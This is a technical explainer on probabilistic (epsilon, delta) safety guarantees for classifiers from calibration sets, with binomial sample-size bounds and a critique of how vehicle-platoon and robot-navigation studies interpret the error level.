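# Probabilistic safety guarantees for classifiers from a calibration set: the error level epsilon and the confidence parameter delta

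## What an error level and a confidence level say about a classifier

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. Many classifiers that matter for safety have only two classes. For example, a content filter separates harmless messages from harmful ones, and a driving system separates situations where it can proceed from those where it can't. All of them make mistakes, and a probabilistic safety guarantee limits how often. It has the form "with probability at least 1−δ, the true error rate is at most ε". The developer chooses ε and δ, then tests the classifier on labelled examples that were not used in training. The guarantee doesn't require a model of how the inputs are distributed or an understanding of how the classifier works. A short calculation gives the number of examples required. For ε = δ = 0.05, 59 examples are enough if the classifier gets every one right.

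Most classifiers compute a numerical score for each input and compare it with a threshold. Here, a higher score means that the input looks safer, and the classifier labels an input safe if its score is above the threshold. A higher threshold lets fewer unsafe inputs through but also blocks more safe ones. After training and freezing the classifier, the developer collects n fresh labelled examples, called the calibration set, and uses them only to choose a threshold or to bound the error at an existing one.

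If all n calibration examples are unsafe inputs, an error is an unsafe input that scores above the threshold, and ε limits the miss rate, the share of unsafe inputs that the classifier declares safe. If the examples are all safe and the scores are reversed, ε limits the false alarm rate. If the examples are a mixture of all inputs, with the safe ones placed at the bottom of the ranking, ε limits the probability that an input is both unsafe and declared safe. The mathematics is the same in all three cases, but ε means something different in each, so readers of such a guarantee need to know which inputs were in the calibration set.

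### Two probabilities

The error level ε concerns the true error, which is the probability that a new unsafe input, drawn at random, scores above the threshold. This probability is a definite number once the classifier and its threshold are fixed, but nobody can observe it directly because it is defined over all future inputs.

The confidence parameter δ concerns the calibration set. The threshold depends on which n examples the developer happened to collect. By bad luck, the set may contain too few of the unsafe inputs that look safe. The threshold then ends up too low and the true error lies above ε. The probability of drawing such a set is at most δ. In symbols:

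P(over calibration sets) [ P(error on a new input) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

*Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) describes two layers of probability, one for the accuracy of the prediction and one for confidence in the sample. The paper is about the set of states that a vehicle or robot can reach, but a classifier's guarantee has the same structure.

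A single average error rate doesn't show how much the error varies from one classifier to another. One procedure might always yield a classifier with an error of 5 percent, while another yields a perfect classifier 95 times in 100 and one that is always wrong the other five times. Averaged over calibration sets, both err on 5 percent of inputs, but the difference would matter a great deal to a hospital that installs one classifier and uses it for years.

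The true error varies enough from one calibration set to the next to matter. In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2018) trained and calibrated a spam classifier eight times on random selections from the same collection of email, each time with a nominal error of 5 percent. The classifier output a set of possible labels, and an error meant that the set didn't contain the right one. On test data the error ran from 4.1 to 7.7 percent. Part of that spread is noise from the finite test set, but a developer who ran the procedure only once could have ended up with any of the eight classifiers.

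Both ε and 1−δ differ from the confidence score that a classifier gives a single input. An image classifier may output "stop sign, 0.97", which is a score for one image and need not match any real-world frequency. A confidence level of 1−δ = 0.95 describes the procedure that produced the threshold, and it is the same for every image.

The word "calibration" causes a similar confusion. Statisticians call a classifier's probabilities calibrated if, among all inputs to which it gives a probability of 0.8, 80 percent really belong to the class. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026), a textbook on distribution-free methods, treats that separate topic in its own chapter. Vovk explains that a calibration set gets its name because it lets one translate raw scores into a probability-type scale. The guarantee holds even if the classifier's probabilities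 are badly calibrated, because only the order of the scores matters. For example, if every score is replaced by its cube, exactly the same inputs end up above the threshold.

A weak classifier therefore gets a guarantee as valid as a strong one. Hulsman (2022) notes in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* that calibrating prediction intervals works for any given predictor, however inaccurate. But a valid guarantee doesn't make a classifier useful, since one that declares nothing safe has a miss rate of zero. If the scores hardly separate safe from unsafe inputs, the threshold has to be so high that nearly every safe input fails too.

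### The binomial bound

Suppose the developer sorts the n calibration scores from highest to lowest and sets the threshold at the r-th score. The r−1 scores before it are above the threshold, so the classifier gets r−1 calibration examples wrong, or fewer if there are ties. When the rank r is 1, the threshold is the highest calibration score and the classifier makes no errors on the calibration set.

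Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Safety Regions Via Finite Families of Scalable Classifiers*, use the central result in this form. Let the calibration scores and the future scores be independent draws from the same distribution, and fix r in advance. Then the probability that the true error exceeds ε is at most

B(r−1; n, ε) = Σ C(n, i) εⁱ (1−ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, with the sum running from i = 0 to i = r−1.

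C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i items out of n. The sum is the probability of at most r−1 heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. To get confidence 1−δ, the developer needs values of n and r that make the sum at most δ.

The proof compares the random threshold with a fixed but unknown number q, the true (1−ε) quantile of the scores of unsafe inputs. This is the lowest score that at most a fraction ε of unsafe inputs exceed. Assume first that the scores vary continuously, so that ties do not occur.

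1. The true error is above ε exactly when the threshold lies below q. This follows from the choice of q: at q the error is no more than ε, and at any lower threshold it is more.
2. The threshold is the r-th highest calibration score. It lies below q exactly when at most r−1 of the calibration scores reach q.
3. Each calibration score reaches q with probability ε, independently of the others. The number that do so behaves like the number of heads in n coin tosses, and the probability of at most r−1 is B(r−1; n, ε).

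Ties change only the last step. Many inputs may share the score q, and then the probability p of reaching q can be greater than ε. The chance of at most r−1 such scores becomes B(r−1; n, p), which is no larger than B(r−1; n, ε) because a coin that lands heads more often is less likely to give few heads. Vovk gives essentially this proof and checks the inequality by differentiating the sum with respect to p. The bound is therefore exact for continuous scores and conservative for all others.

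The developer does not know q and does not need to, because the chance that a score reaches it is ε for any continuous distribution, whether the scores cluster, spread out or have long tails. The guarantee is therefore distribution-free.

### How the true error is distributed

For continuous scores, the exact distribution of the true error is known, and it shows how large the error can be when the calibration set is unlucky. For each of the n calibration scores, take the fraction of unsafe inputs that score higher. These fractions are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the original scores, and the true error is the r-th smallest of them. It therefore follows the Beta(r, n−r+1) distribution, which has mean r/(n+1) and variance r(n−r+1) / ((n+1)²(n+2)).

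This agrees with the binomial bound. The r-th smallest of n uniform numbers exceeds ε exactly when at most r−1 of them fall between 0 and ε, which again has probability B(r−1; n, ε). Hulsman shows that the Beta curve remains valid as a worst case when there are ties.

With n = 59 and r = 1, the true error averages 1/60, or 1.7 percent. It exceeds 5 percent for 4.8 percent of calibration sets, just under δ = 0.05, and exceeds 10 percent for only 0.2 percent of them. With n = 1,000 and r = 39, the true error averages 3.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. It again exceeds 5 percent for just under one calibration set in twenty, but exceeds 6 percent for only about one in a thousand. Both designs have the same (0.05, 0.05) guarantee, but when the guarantee fails with the larger calibration set, the error is nearly always only slightly above 5 percent.

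An average guarantee controls only the mean error over calibration sets, so the error with a particular calibration set can be higher. With n = 1,000 and a rank of r = 50, the error distribution is centred on 5 percent, but the error level that holds with 95 percent confidence is about 6.2 percent, according to Hulsman's tables.

### How many examples

With r = 1 the binomial sum has a single term, (1−ε)ⁿ. This is the chance that n independent unsafe inputs all miss the top fraction ε of scores, so that the calibration set contains no warning of what lies up there. Setting it to at most δ gives

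n ≥ ln δ / ln(1−ε).

At ε = δ = 0.05, the smallest number of calibration examples n that satisfies (1 − ε)^n ≤ δ is 59, since 0.95^58 is about 0.0510 and 0.95^59 is about 0.0485. At ε = 0.01, n is 299 for δ = 0.05 and 1,375 for a δ of one in a million.

The required number of examples, n, rises much faster as ε shrinks than as δ shrinks. Cutting ε from 0.05 to 0.01 takes five times as many examples, while cutting δ from 0.05 to one in a million, a factor of 50,000, takes less than five times as many. Each further example multiplies the failure probability by 1−ε, so n grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. Dividing the failure probability by ten takes about 45 more examples at ε = 0.05 and about 229 more at ε = 0.01. There is therefore little reason to settle for δ = 0.05 where a failed guarantee would do serious harm. A very small ε is harder to guarantee, because at 95 percent confidence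 the developer needs about 3/ε examples without an error. For an error level of one in a million, that means about three million unsafe inputs with reliable labels.

A threshold that allows no calibration errors sits at the single most misleading example in the set, so one odd input or wrong label can push it so high that the classifier rejects most safe inputs. Tolerating a few errors makes the threshold less fragile but requires a larger calibration set, whose size n is given by the binomial sum. At epsilon = delta = 0.05, tolerating one error raises n from 59 to 93, and tolerating two raises it to 124.

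A larger calibration set lets the developer tolerate a larger share of errors. Hulsman tabulates the largest number of tolerated errors for common settings. For ε = δ = 0.05, it is 1 at n = 100, 38 at n = 1,000 (which is why a calibration set of 1,000 allows r = 39), 463 at n = 10,000, and 4,886 at n = 100,000. As a share of the calibration set, this rises from 1 percent to 3.8, 4.6 and 4.9 percent, but stays below the 5 percent that ε allows. The difference is a safety margin against an unlucky draw of the calibration set. It is roughly 1.6 standard deviations of the observed error rate, or 1.6 × √(ε(1−ε)/n), so it halves each time n quadruples. A stricter δ widens the margin only slowly. At n = 1,000, the number of tolerated errors falls from 38 to 34 at δ = 0.01 and to 29 at δ = 0.001.

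Finding the best n and r requires a computer, or at least a table. Two simpler formulas avoid the binomial sum, at a price.

Carlevaro and colleagues let r grow in step with n. If r is εn/2, rounded up, so that the classifier may make about half as many calibration errors as ε would suggest, then it is enough to have

n ≥ (7.47/ε) ln(1/δ).

For ε = δ = 0.05, this gives n = 448 with r = 12. The formula is cautious, since by the exact sum n = 361 is already enough for r = 12. The factor 7.47 comes from choosing to use half of the error allowance εn. Using nine tenths of it, with r close to 0.9εn, raises the factor in the same general formula to almost 200.

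The other shortcut is Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average of independent, bounded quantities strays from its expected value. Write Δ for the gap between ε and the tolerated share of errors, (r−1)/n. By Hoeffding's inequality, the binomial sum is at most exp(−2nΔ²), so the guarantee holds if

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2Δ²).

For δ = 0.05 and a gap of 0.05, this bound requires 600 calibration examples. If ε is also 0.05, the classifier must make no errors on those examples, but by the exact binomial sum, 59 error-free examples are enough. With 600 examples, the exact sum would allow about twenty errors. Vovk, who derives a version of this bound, calls it simple but somewhat crude.

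| Rule | Calibration errors tolerated | n at ε = 0.05, δ = 0.05 | n at ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial sum, r = 1 | 0 | 59 | 299 |
| Explicit bound, r = ⌈εn/2⌉ | 11 | 448 | 2,238 |
| Hoeffding's inequality, gap equal to ε | 0 | 600 | 14,979 |

When ε shrinks by a factor of five, the exact rule and the explicit bound require five times as many examples, and Hoeffding's inequality requires twenty-five times as many. If errors occur with probability ε, the observed error rate has a standard deviation of about √(ε/n). This is small when errors are rare, and the binomial sum reflects that. To tell an error rate of ε from one of ε/2, the standard deviation has to be small compared with ε/2, which happens once n is a sufficiently large multiple of 1/ε. Hoeffding's inequality does not take into account that errors are rare. It allows for the largest variation any yes-or-no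 quantity can have, that of a fair coin, which gives a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). For this to be small compared with ε, n has to be a sufficiently large multiple of 1/ε².

The required number of examples grows like 1/ε only if the developer leaves a fixed share of the error allowance unused. If the tolerated error rate must come within a small distance Δ of ε, the exact sum also requires a number of examples that grows roughly like ε(1−ε)/Δ². The factor of almost 200 for nine tenths of the allowance is an example. For the small error levels usual in safety work, there is no good reason to accept Hoeffding's figure when software can evaluate the exact sum instantly. Hoeffding's inequality is useful in proofs and in cases where the loss is not simply right or wrong.

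### Several bounds from one calibration set

The theorem covers one classifier and one rank, both fixed before the developer looks at the calibration scores. But developers usually try several classifiers, or several settings of one, and keep whichever does best on the calibration set. This favours a classifier that did well partly by chance, so the probability that its true error exceeds ε may well be greater than δ.

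The standard remedy is the union bound. The probability that at least one of m bounds fails is at most the sum of their failure probabilities, so a developer with ten candidates who wants an overall δ of 0.05 uses δ = 0.005 for each. With probability at least 0.95, all ten bounds hold together, and the developer may choose freely among the candidates. The bounds can all use the same calibration set because the union bound does not require them to be independent. The correction is still practical. At ε = 0.05 and n = 1,000, it lowers the number of tolerated errors from 38 to 32. With no tolerated errors, it raises the minimum calibration set size from 59 to 104 examples.

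The same problem can arise even with one classifier, if the developer picks r after seeing the scores. Dietrich and colleagues found this mistake in earlier work on reachable sets, where the researchers had counted the errors on the sample and then set the error rate as if they had chosen that count beforehand. The mistake can be fixed with a union bound over every possible count from 0 to n, which assigns each count an equal share of δ, δ/(n+1).

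A threshold needs no correction if the developer fixed it before collecting the calibration set. The number k of errors on the n examples then follows a binomial distribution with the true error as its success probability. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the true error is the largest error rate p for which B(k; n, p) is at least δ. Dietrich and colleagues call this the holdout method and prove that it always gives a tighter bound than the corrected version for the same count. Developers use the corrected version to adjust a classifier until it meets a chosen ε, and the holdout method to measure the ε that an unchanged classifier meets. With 59 examples and no errors, both methods use the same calculation, which engineers apply as the 95/95 rule.

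### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee is distribution-free, but it still assumes that the calibration examples and future inputs are independent draws from the same distribution. Without independence, the number of high scores is no longer binomial, so step 3 of the proof fails.

Dependence is common. A thousand frames from a single drive show the same road, weather and camera, and may carry little more information than a few frames from separate drives. Using n = 1,000 in the formula then greatly overstates the confidence, because the number of independent draws is far smaller. Near-duplicates in a collection of text cause the same problem.

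A weaker condition, exchangeability, is enough for an average guarantee. Examples are exchangeable if every order of them is equally likely. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that this is not enough for a high-probability guarantee, as a deck of cards shows. Suppose we shuffle cards numbered 1 to 1,001, use the first 1,000 as calibration scores and treat the last as the future input. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the binomial sum allows r = 85. The last card is higher than the 85th highest calibration card exactly when it is one of the 85 highest in the deck, which has a probability of 85/1,001, or 8.5 percent. This is the error averaged over shuffles, and it is below ε. But the cards are not independent, because the first 1,000 determine the last. Given the calibration set, the error is therefore either 0 or 100 percent, and it is 100 percent for 8.5 percent of shuffles, more than the 5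 percent that δ allows.

Training on the calibration examples also breaks independence, because the score function then depends on all of them and so the scores depend on one another. Angelopoulos and colleagues study full conformal prediction, a method that uses every example for both training and calibration. They construct a score function for which the true error is 100 percent with a probability close to ε when n is large, even though the average error stays within ε. They designed this score function to fail, and the scores that people use in practice may behave much better, but the result rules out a general high-probability guarantee for full conformal prediction. Keeping the calibration set strictly separate from training leaves less data for training, but the theorem then applies to any score function.

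### Origins

The mathematics is older than machine learning. Walter Shewhart, a founder of industrial quality control, had asked for ways to make guarantees about mass-produced lots of parts, and in 1941 the statistician Samuel Wilks supplied them, calling them tolerance limits. Wilks took the range between two ranked values of a sample and showed that the share of the population inside it has a distribution that depends only on the ranks. As Hulsman recounts, Abraham Wald extended the method to several measurements at once in 1943, and John Tukey to regions of any shape in 1947. Computer scientists developed the same kind of guarantee separately. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, defined a class of concepts as learnable if an algorithm can, with probability at least 1−1/h and in a feasible number of steps, find a rule whose error is at most 1/h. The single parameter h sets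 both ε and δ, which each equal 1/h, and Valiant noted that two separate parameters would be more precise. Later authors adopted two and named the framework "probably approximately correct", or PAC, where "probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to ε. Valiant's main lemma concerns the same binomial tail. It shows that 2h(r + ln h) trials are enough to make fewer than r successes unlikely. For h = 20 and r = 1, this formula gives 160 trials, while the exact number needed is 59. Vovk combined the two approaches in a paper whose conference version appeared in 2012. It defines a predictor as (ε, δ)-valid if, for every distribution of the data, its true error is at most ε with probability at least 1−δ, and it shows that applying Wilks's rule to the scores of a calibration set produces such a predictor.

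## A collision-free region for braking vehicle platoons

A vehicle platoon is a line of vehicles that follow one another closely and exchange data by radio, so that each can react when the leader brakes. High speeds and small gaps make a platoon efficient but leave less room to stop. Carlevaro and colleagues tested their version of the binomial bound on platoons. They looked for the combinations of speed, distance, braking force and radio quality at which the leader can brake without causing a collision, and attached an ε and a δ to the result. The braking events were simulated, so the guarantee covers only events like those.

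### A classifier with one adjustable parameter

The classifier computes a number f(x, ρ) from a description x of a braking event and a parameter ρ that the developer can set. It labels the event safe if the number is negative. Carlevaro and colleagues call such a classifier scalable if, for every event, f rises continuously with ρ, from below zero when ρ is very low to above zero when ρ is very high. Raising ρ can then move events only from "safe" to "unsafe", so the region labeled safe at one value of ρ contains the regions labeled safe at all higher values.

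Each event x therefore lies on the boundary at exactly one value of ρ, written ρ̄(x). The classifier labels the event safe when ρ is below that value. In the terms used so far, ρ̄(x) is the score and ρ is the threshold.

Almost any classifier can be made to meet this condition. If an ordinary classifier declares x safe when a score g(x) is negative, the developer can use g(x) + ρ instead, which increases with ρ and crosses zero at ρ̄(x) = −g(x). This works for neural networks as well as simple formulas and needs no retraining. Carlevaro, Narteni and colleagues (2024) applied it to deep image classifiers in *A probabilistic scaling approach to conformal predictions in binary image classification*.

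The platoon study used three older types of classifier. A support vector machine (SVM) separates the two classes with a surface, and changing ρ translates a flat surface and expands or contracts a curved one. Support vector data description (SVDD) encloses the safe examples in the smallest suitable sphere, and the study subtracts ρ from the squared radius. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, and the study includes ρ in the formula for that probability. All three classifiers used a Gaussian kernel, a measure of similarity between events that allows the boundary to be curved.

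The sphere came first. Carlevaro's doctoral thesis, *Mathematical Methods for eXplainable and Reliable Machine Learning in Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, describes starting from SVDD because its radius is an obvious parameter to adjust. One early algorithm reduced the radius to limit the number of misclassified points, and another fitted successive spheres until the errors fell below a limit. Both worked on the data at hand but had only empirical support. The guarantee came from probabilistic scaling, a method from control engineering. *Chance-constrained sets approximation*, by Mammarella, Mirasierra and colleagues, describes how to use random samples to scale a set of simple shape until it satisfies a constraint with the required probability.

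### From calibration events to a region

The developer chooses the calibration set size n and the rank r from the binomial sum, as before. The calibration set is a random sample of all events, with and without collisions. The rest is short:

1. Pick out the unsafe events in the calibration set.
2. For each of them, compute ρ̄(x), the value of ρ at which it meets the boundary.
3. Sort these values from highest to lowest and set ρ to the r-th.
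4. Declare safe every new event whose ρ̄(x) is above this ρ.

Suppose n = 93 and r = 2, which is enough for ε = δ = 0.05. If 40 of the 93 events are collisions and the three highest values of ρ̄ among them are 1.7, 1.2 and 0.8, the developer sets ρ to 1.2. The collision at 1.7 stays inside the region. The one at 1.2 lies on the boundary, which counts as unsafe, and the other 38 lie outside.

Carlevaro and colleagues call the result a probabilistic safety region. With probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the calibration set, it satisfies

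P(the event is unsafe and lies in the region) ≤ ε.

The procedure needs a separate rule for a calibration set with fewer than r unsafe events, because then there is no r-th value. In that case, the safe region is the entire input space. This follows from the same arithmetic. If more than 5 percent of all events were collisions, a sample of 93 would contain at most one collision less than 5 percent of the time. A developer who finds only one can therefore be 95 percent confident that collisions make up at most 5 percent of events, so a classifier that labels every event safe already meets the bound.

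The proof handles both cases by giving every safe event the score −1 and every unsafe event the score ρ̄/(1+|ρ̄|), which keeps the order of the ρ̄ values but puts them between −1 and 1. Safe events therefore always rank last. The binomial bound then applies to all n scores, and a new event's score exceeds the r-th highest score with probability at most ε. If at least r calibration events are unsafe, the r-th highest score belongs to an unsafe event, and only a new event that is unsafe and inside the region can exceed it. If fewer than r are unsafe, the r-th highest score is −1. Every unsafe event exceeds that score, so at most a fraction ε of all events can be unsafe.

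Because safe events take part in the ranking, n counts the whole calibration set and not only the collisions.

The rule for few unsafe events matters in real traffic because a classifier that never warns anyone satisfies the guarantee if collisions are rarer than ε. If one braking event in 10,000 ended in a collision, a bound with ε = 0.01 would be worthless, and a developer would need an ε well below 0.0001. At ε = 0.00001 and δ = 0.000001, the explicit formula with the factor 7.47 requires about 10.3 million events. The simulated platoons avoid this problem because the simulation covered many dangerous conditions. Carlevaro and colleagues note that the training data may have a different mix from the calibration data, but that the guarantee applies only to the distribution from which the calibration set was drawn.

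### Twenty thousand braking events

The data came from 20,000 events simulated in Plexe, a platooning simulator. In each event, the platoon reached a steady speed and spacing before the leader braked with a force of 1,000 to 8,000 newtons. The platoons had four to nine vehicles, with initial gaps of 4 to 9 metres and speeds of 10 to 90 km/h. Two measures of radio quality, a fixed delay and the share of lost packets, ranged from 0 to 0.5. The classifier also received the vehicles' masses, their initial acceleration and the tuning of the controller. The simulation recorded a collision when the gap between two neighbouring vehicles fell to a lower limit, for example 2 metres, so some recorded collisions would have been near misses.

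The experiment used 3,000 events for training. With δ fixed at one in a million, the calibration sets had 10,320 events for ε = 0.01, 2,064 for ε = 0.05 and 1,032 for ε = 0.1. These sizes follow from the 7.47 formula, which goes with the rank r = ⌈εn/2⌉. Since εn is the same each time, r is 52 in all three cases, and each region contains 51 collisions from its calibration set.

The formula is conservative. At ε = 0.01, the exact binomial sum gives a probability of about 8 in a billion that the guarantee fails, far below one in a million. With the same 10,320 events, the exact sum would have allowed 58 collisions inside the region.

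The paper is less consistent about calibration set sizes in a synthetic example that comes before the platoons. There the authors drew safe and unsafe points with equal probability from two overlapping clouds in the plane, again with δ at one in a million. They report using the formula, with 146 calibration points for ε = 0.5 and 7,261 for ε = 0.01. The formula actually gives 207 and 10,321. It would produce the smaller numbers only if δ were about 6 in 100,000. A likelier explanation is that they came from a different bound, for a fixed number of tolerated errors k:

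n ≥ (k + L + √(2kL)) / ε, with L = ln(1/δ).

For k = 30 and δ = one in a million, this bound gives exactly 146 and 7,261. The paper does not mention k = 30, which is inferred from these numbers. The discrepancy weakens the guarantee only slightly, if at all. If the calibration at n = 7,261 allowed 30 errors, the failure probability is about one in 100 million. If it allowed r = ⌈εn/2⌉ = 37, the probability is about 1.4 in a million, compared with the stated one in a million.

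With ε = 0.5, the guarantee in this example allows a classifier that declares the whole plane safe. Half of the points are unsafe, so that classifier has a joint error of exactly 0.5.

### Nine settings and one calibration set

Each classifier has two hyperparameters, numbers that the developer fixes before training. One, η, controls how far the boundary may bend to fit the training events. The other, τ, is the penalty weight for training errors on collisions, and errors on collision-free events have weight 1−τ. The values tried were 0.01, 0.1 and 1 for η and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for τ, which makes nine settings for each type of classifier.

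A poor setting still gets a valid guarantee, but its region may be too small to be useful. Quality was measured by the number of collision-free calibration events inside the region. At ε = 0.01, this number ranged from 825 to 2,361 for the SVM, from 2,395 to 3,548 for SVDD, and from 5,350 to 5,378 for logistic regression. The highest count was more than six times the lowest, even though the regions had the same ε and δ.

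The setting with the highest count is chosen, and the count is computed from the same calibration set that fixed ρ. The union bound accounts for this reuse by multiplying the failure probability B(r−1; n, ε) by the number of settings m.

The largest calibration set, with 10,320 events, is enough for all nine guarantees at ε = 0.01 to hold together at the original δ of one in a million. If each setting had a failure probability of δ, the total would be nine in a million, and correcting for this in the explicit formula would raise the set to 11,962 events, an increase of 16 percent. But the formula requires more events than necessary. With 10,320 events, the failure probability for each setting is about 8 in a billion, so the total for nine is about 7 in 100 million. The total also stays below δ if the developer chooses among the three types of classifier as well, which makes 27 candidates.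 By this calculation, the calibration set could support about 120 candidates before the total reached one in a million.

The developer must fix a finite list of candidates before seeing the calibration scores. If a search program proposes new settings in response to earlier results, m must count every setting the program could have reached, including those it never tried. If η can take any value in an interval, no finite m is large enough, so the developer needs either a grid of values or a second calibration set for the final choice.

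### Which error does ε limit?

The theorem limits the joint error, the probability that a braking event lies in the region and ends in a collision. Carlevaro and colleagues write this correctly as a formula. In the sentence below it, however, they explain it as the probability of an unsafe event "conditioned to" the event being in the region. That is a different quantity, the error among accepted inputs, and the two are related by a simple division:

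error among accepted inputs = joint error / share of inputs that the classifier accepts.

The error among accepted inputs is at least as large as the joint error, and for a small region it can be many times larger. In the extreme case, if a region contained 1 percent of all events and all of them were collisions, its joint error would be 1 percent, and the guarantee with ε = 0.01 would still hold.

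The platoon results contain a less extreme case. With ε = 0.01, η = 0.01 and τ = 0.1, the SVM's region contains 825 collision-free calibration events and, because the rank is 52, 51 collisions. Those collisions are 0.5 percent of all 10,320 calibration events, well within ε, but 5.8 percent of the 876 events inside the region. Reading ε = 0.01 as a limit of one collision per hundred events inside the region would therefore understate the collision rate on the calibration data by a factor of nearly six.

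Which figure matters depends on how people use the region. If the classifier only issues warnings and the platoon meets the same mix of situations as before, the joint error is the share of all braking events that end in a collision without a warning. The paper describes the regions as operational regions where safety can be guaranteed, which implies a stronger use than issuing warnings. If a controller keeps the platoon inside the region, every braking event is an accepted one. Collisions then happen at the rate among accepted inputs, 5.8 percent in this example, provided the mix of events inside the region stays the same.

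The miss rate, the share of collisions that fall inside the region, is a third candidate. At ε = 0.1, one logistic regression region contains 597 of the collision-free events in a calibration set of 1,032 events, so at most 435 are collisions. The 51 collisions inside the region are 4.9 percent of all events, 7.9 percent of the accepted events, and at least 11.7 percent of the collisions. The 10 percent guarantee applies only to the first figure, so the miss rate can exceed 10 percent, as it does here.

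The difference is easy to miss in experiments. The rank r = ⌈εn/2⌉ uses only half of the error allowance, so the joint error is near ε/2. Many regions in this line of work contain about half of the data, and dividing ε/2 by one half gives an error of about ε among accepted inputs. An experiment can therefore seem to confirm the conditional reading. This agreement with ε disappears when the region is much smaller, as with the SVM above.

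Choosing the setting whose region contains the most collision-free events minimizes the share of collisions among the calibration events inside, because the number of collisions inside is always 51. For the SVM at ε = 0.01, the best of the nine settings lowers that share from 5.8 to 2.1 percent. This is still more than twice ε, and it is an observed share with no guarantee. A valid bound on the error among accepted inputs requires a different calculation, which developers of image classifiers that may abstain have worked out.

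### Reported errors that are too high

According to the theory, with r = 52, the joint error in the test results should average 0.5 percent at ε = 0.01, 2.5 percent at ε = 0.05 and 5.0 percent at ε = 0.1. It should vary little between calibration sets, with standard deviations of about 0.07, 0.35 and 0.7 percentage points respectively.

The reported values are much higher. Carlevaro and colleagues give the "empirical probability" of a collision inside the region, rounded to two decimals, for 81 combinations of classifier, setting and ε. Of these values, 28 are above ε and another 32 equal it after rounding. The table below compares some of them with the shares implied by the calibration counts.

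| Classifier (η, τ) | ε | Collision-free calibration events inside | Collisions inside, as a share of all calibration events | Collisions inside, as a share of accepted calibration events | Reported on test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM (0.01, 0.1) | 0.01 | 825 | 0.5% | 5.8% | 4% |
| SVM (1, 0.9) | 0.01 | 2,361 | 0.5% | 2.1% | 1% |
| SVDD (1, 0.9) | 0.01 | 3,548 | 0.5% | 1.4% | 1% |
| Logistic regression (0.1, 0.1) | 0.01 | 5,378 | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% |
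| Logistic regression (1, 0.9) | 0.05 | 889 | 2.5% | 5.4% | 0% |
| SVM (0.01, 0.9) | 0.1 | 357 | 4.9% | 12.5% | 16% |
| SVDD (1, 0.9) | 0.1 | 529 | 4.9% | 8.8% | 9% |

Bad luck with the calibration set can't explain this. The chance that even one of the 81 true joint errors exceeds its ε is below one in a million. Noise in the test data is too small as well. If the authors tested on all the remaining events, they had 6,680 at ε = 0.01, and the observed joint error would have varied by only about 0.1 percentage points around the true one. (Their formula for the size of the test set subtracts the calibration set from the 3,000 training events, which gives a negative number for the largest calibration set and is presumably a slip.)

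The paper does not discuss the gap, so any explanation is an inference. It may report the error among accepted inputs but label it as the joint error, in line with its verbal definition. This explanation fits SVDD well, since all 27 reported values lie within about one percentage point of the share of collisions among accepted calibration events. The SVM values follow the same pattern more loosely. They are higher for smaller regions but differ from that share by up to about four percentage points. The explanation fails for logistic regression, where about 5 percent of the accepted calibration events at ε = 0.05 are collisions but the reported errors are 3 percent or less.

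Miss rates would not fit the values either. For each classifier, all nine settings leave 51 collisions from the same calibration set inside the region, so their miss rates should be nearly equal, but the SVM values at ε = 0.01 range from 1 to 4 percent.

Another possibility is that the test events differed from the calibration events, perhaps because the simulation runs were split in order rather than at random. In that case the theorem would not apply to the test results. The counts for logistic regression suggest that something did change from one ε to the next. For one trained classifier, a larger ε must give a larger region. Yet the collision-free events inside the logistic regression regions make up 52 percent of the calibration set at ε = 0.01, 43 to 46 percent at ε = 0.05, and 54 to 58 percent at ε = 0.1. The drop at ε = 0.05 is too large to be chance, so the classifier may have been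 retrained, or the data drawn differently, for each ε.

None of this affects the theorem, whose proof is sound. But the platoon table does not confirm the theorem, because it doesn't show whether the regions kept their joint error below ε. A simulator could easily settle this by drawing a fresh random sample of events and dividing the number of collisions inside each region by the total number of events.

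### The same ε in robot navigation

The ambiguity also appears in later work by overlapping groups of researchers. *Conformal Predictions for Probabilistically Robust Scalable Machine Learning Classification* (Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues, 2024) builds a similar region with conformal prediction, which gives each input a set of plausible labels. If an unsafe input lies in the region, its true label is missing from that set. True labels are missing for at most a fraction ε of all inputs, so the joint error is again at most ε, but this guarantee holds only on average and has no δ. The abstract and conclusion nevertheless describe ε as a limit on the error for points in the region.

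Narteni, Carlevaro and colleagues applied the method to mobile robots in *Ensuring Safe Social Navigation via Explainable Probabilistic and Conformal Safety Regions*. They simulated 10,000 runs in which 20 small robots crossed paths between four targets, and they called a run safe if it had no collisions. The classifier used three parameters of the robots' behaviour, including the safety margin that each robot kept from obstacles. They state the theorem in its joint form, but they describe the aim as limiting the miss rate, the share of collision runs that the classifier declares safe, which they call the false positive rate. With ε = 0.1, n = 5,000 and r = 250, they report a miss rate of 7 percent on test data.

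That is below 10 percent, but the theorem does not guarantee it. The region contains 249 collision runs from the calibration set, or 5 percent of that set. The error rates in the paper imply that roughly 45 percent of all runs involved a collision, so the miss rate on the calibration data would be about 11 percent.

Narteni and colleagues also replaced the curved boundary with simple rules that people can read. Their final rule classifies a run as safe if the safety margin is above 0.07 metres or if the robots adjust their speed within 0.25 seconds. It misclassifies 21 percent of the collision runs as safe, three times as many as the region it approximates. The rule is a new classifier, so the guarantee for the original region does not apply to it, and it would need its own calibration.

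Toscano-Duran, Gonzalez-Diaz and colleagues (2025) continued this work with the same simulator in *Safe and Efficient Social Navigation through Explainable Safety Regions*. They replaced the classifier's inputs, the behaviour parameters, with statistics on how evenly the robots were spread out during the run. These statistics are available only after a run ends, so the region can be used to sort finished simulations but not yet to warn of a collision, as the authors acknowledge. They state the guarantee in conditional form, P(unsafe | in the region) ≤ ε with confidence 1−δ, and refer for the details to the platoon paper, whose theorem proves only the joint form.

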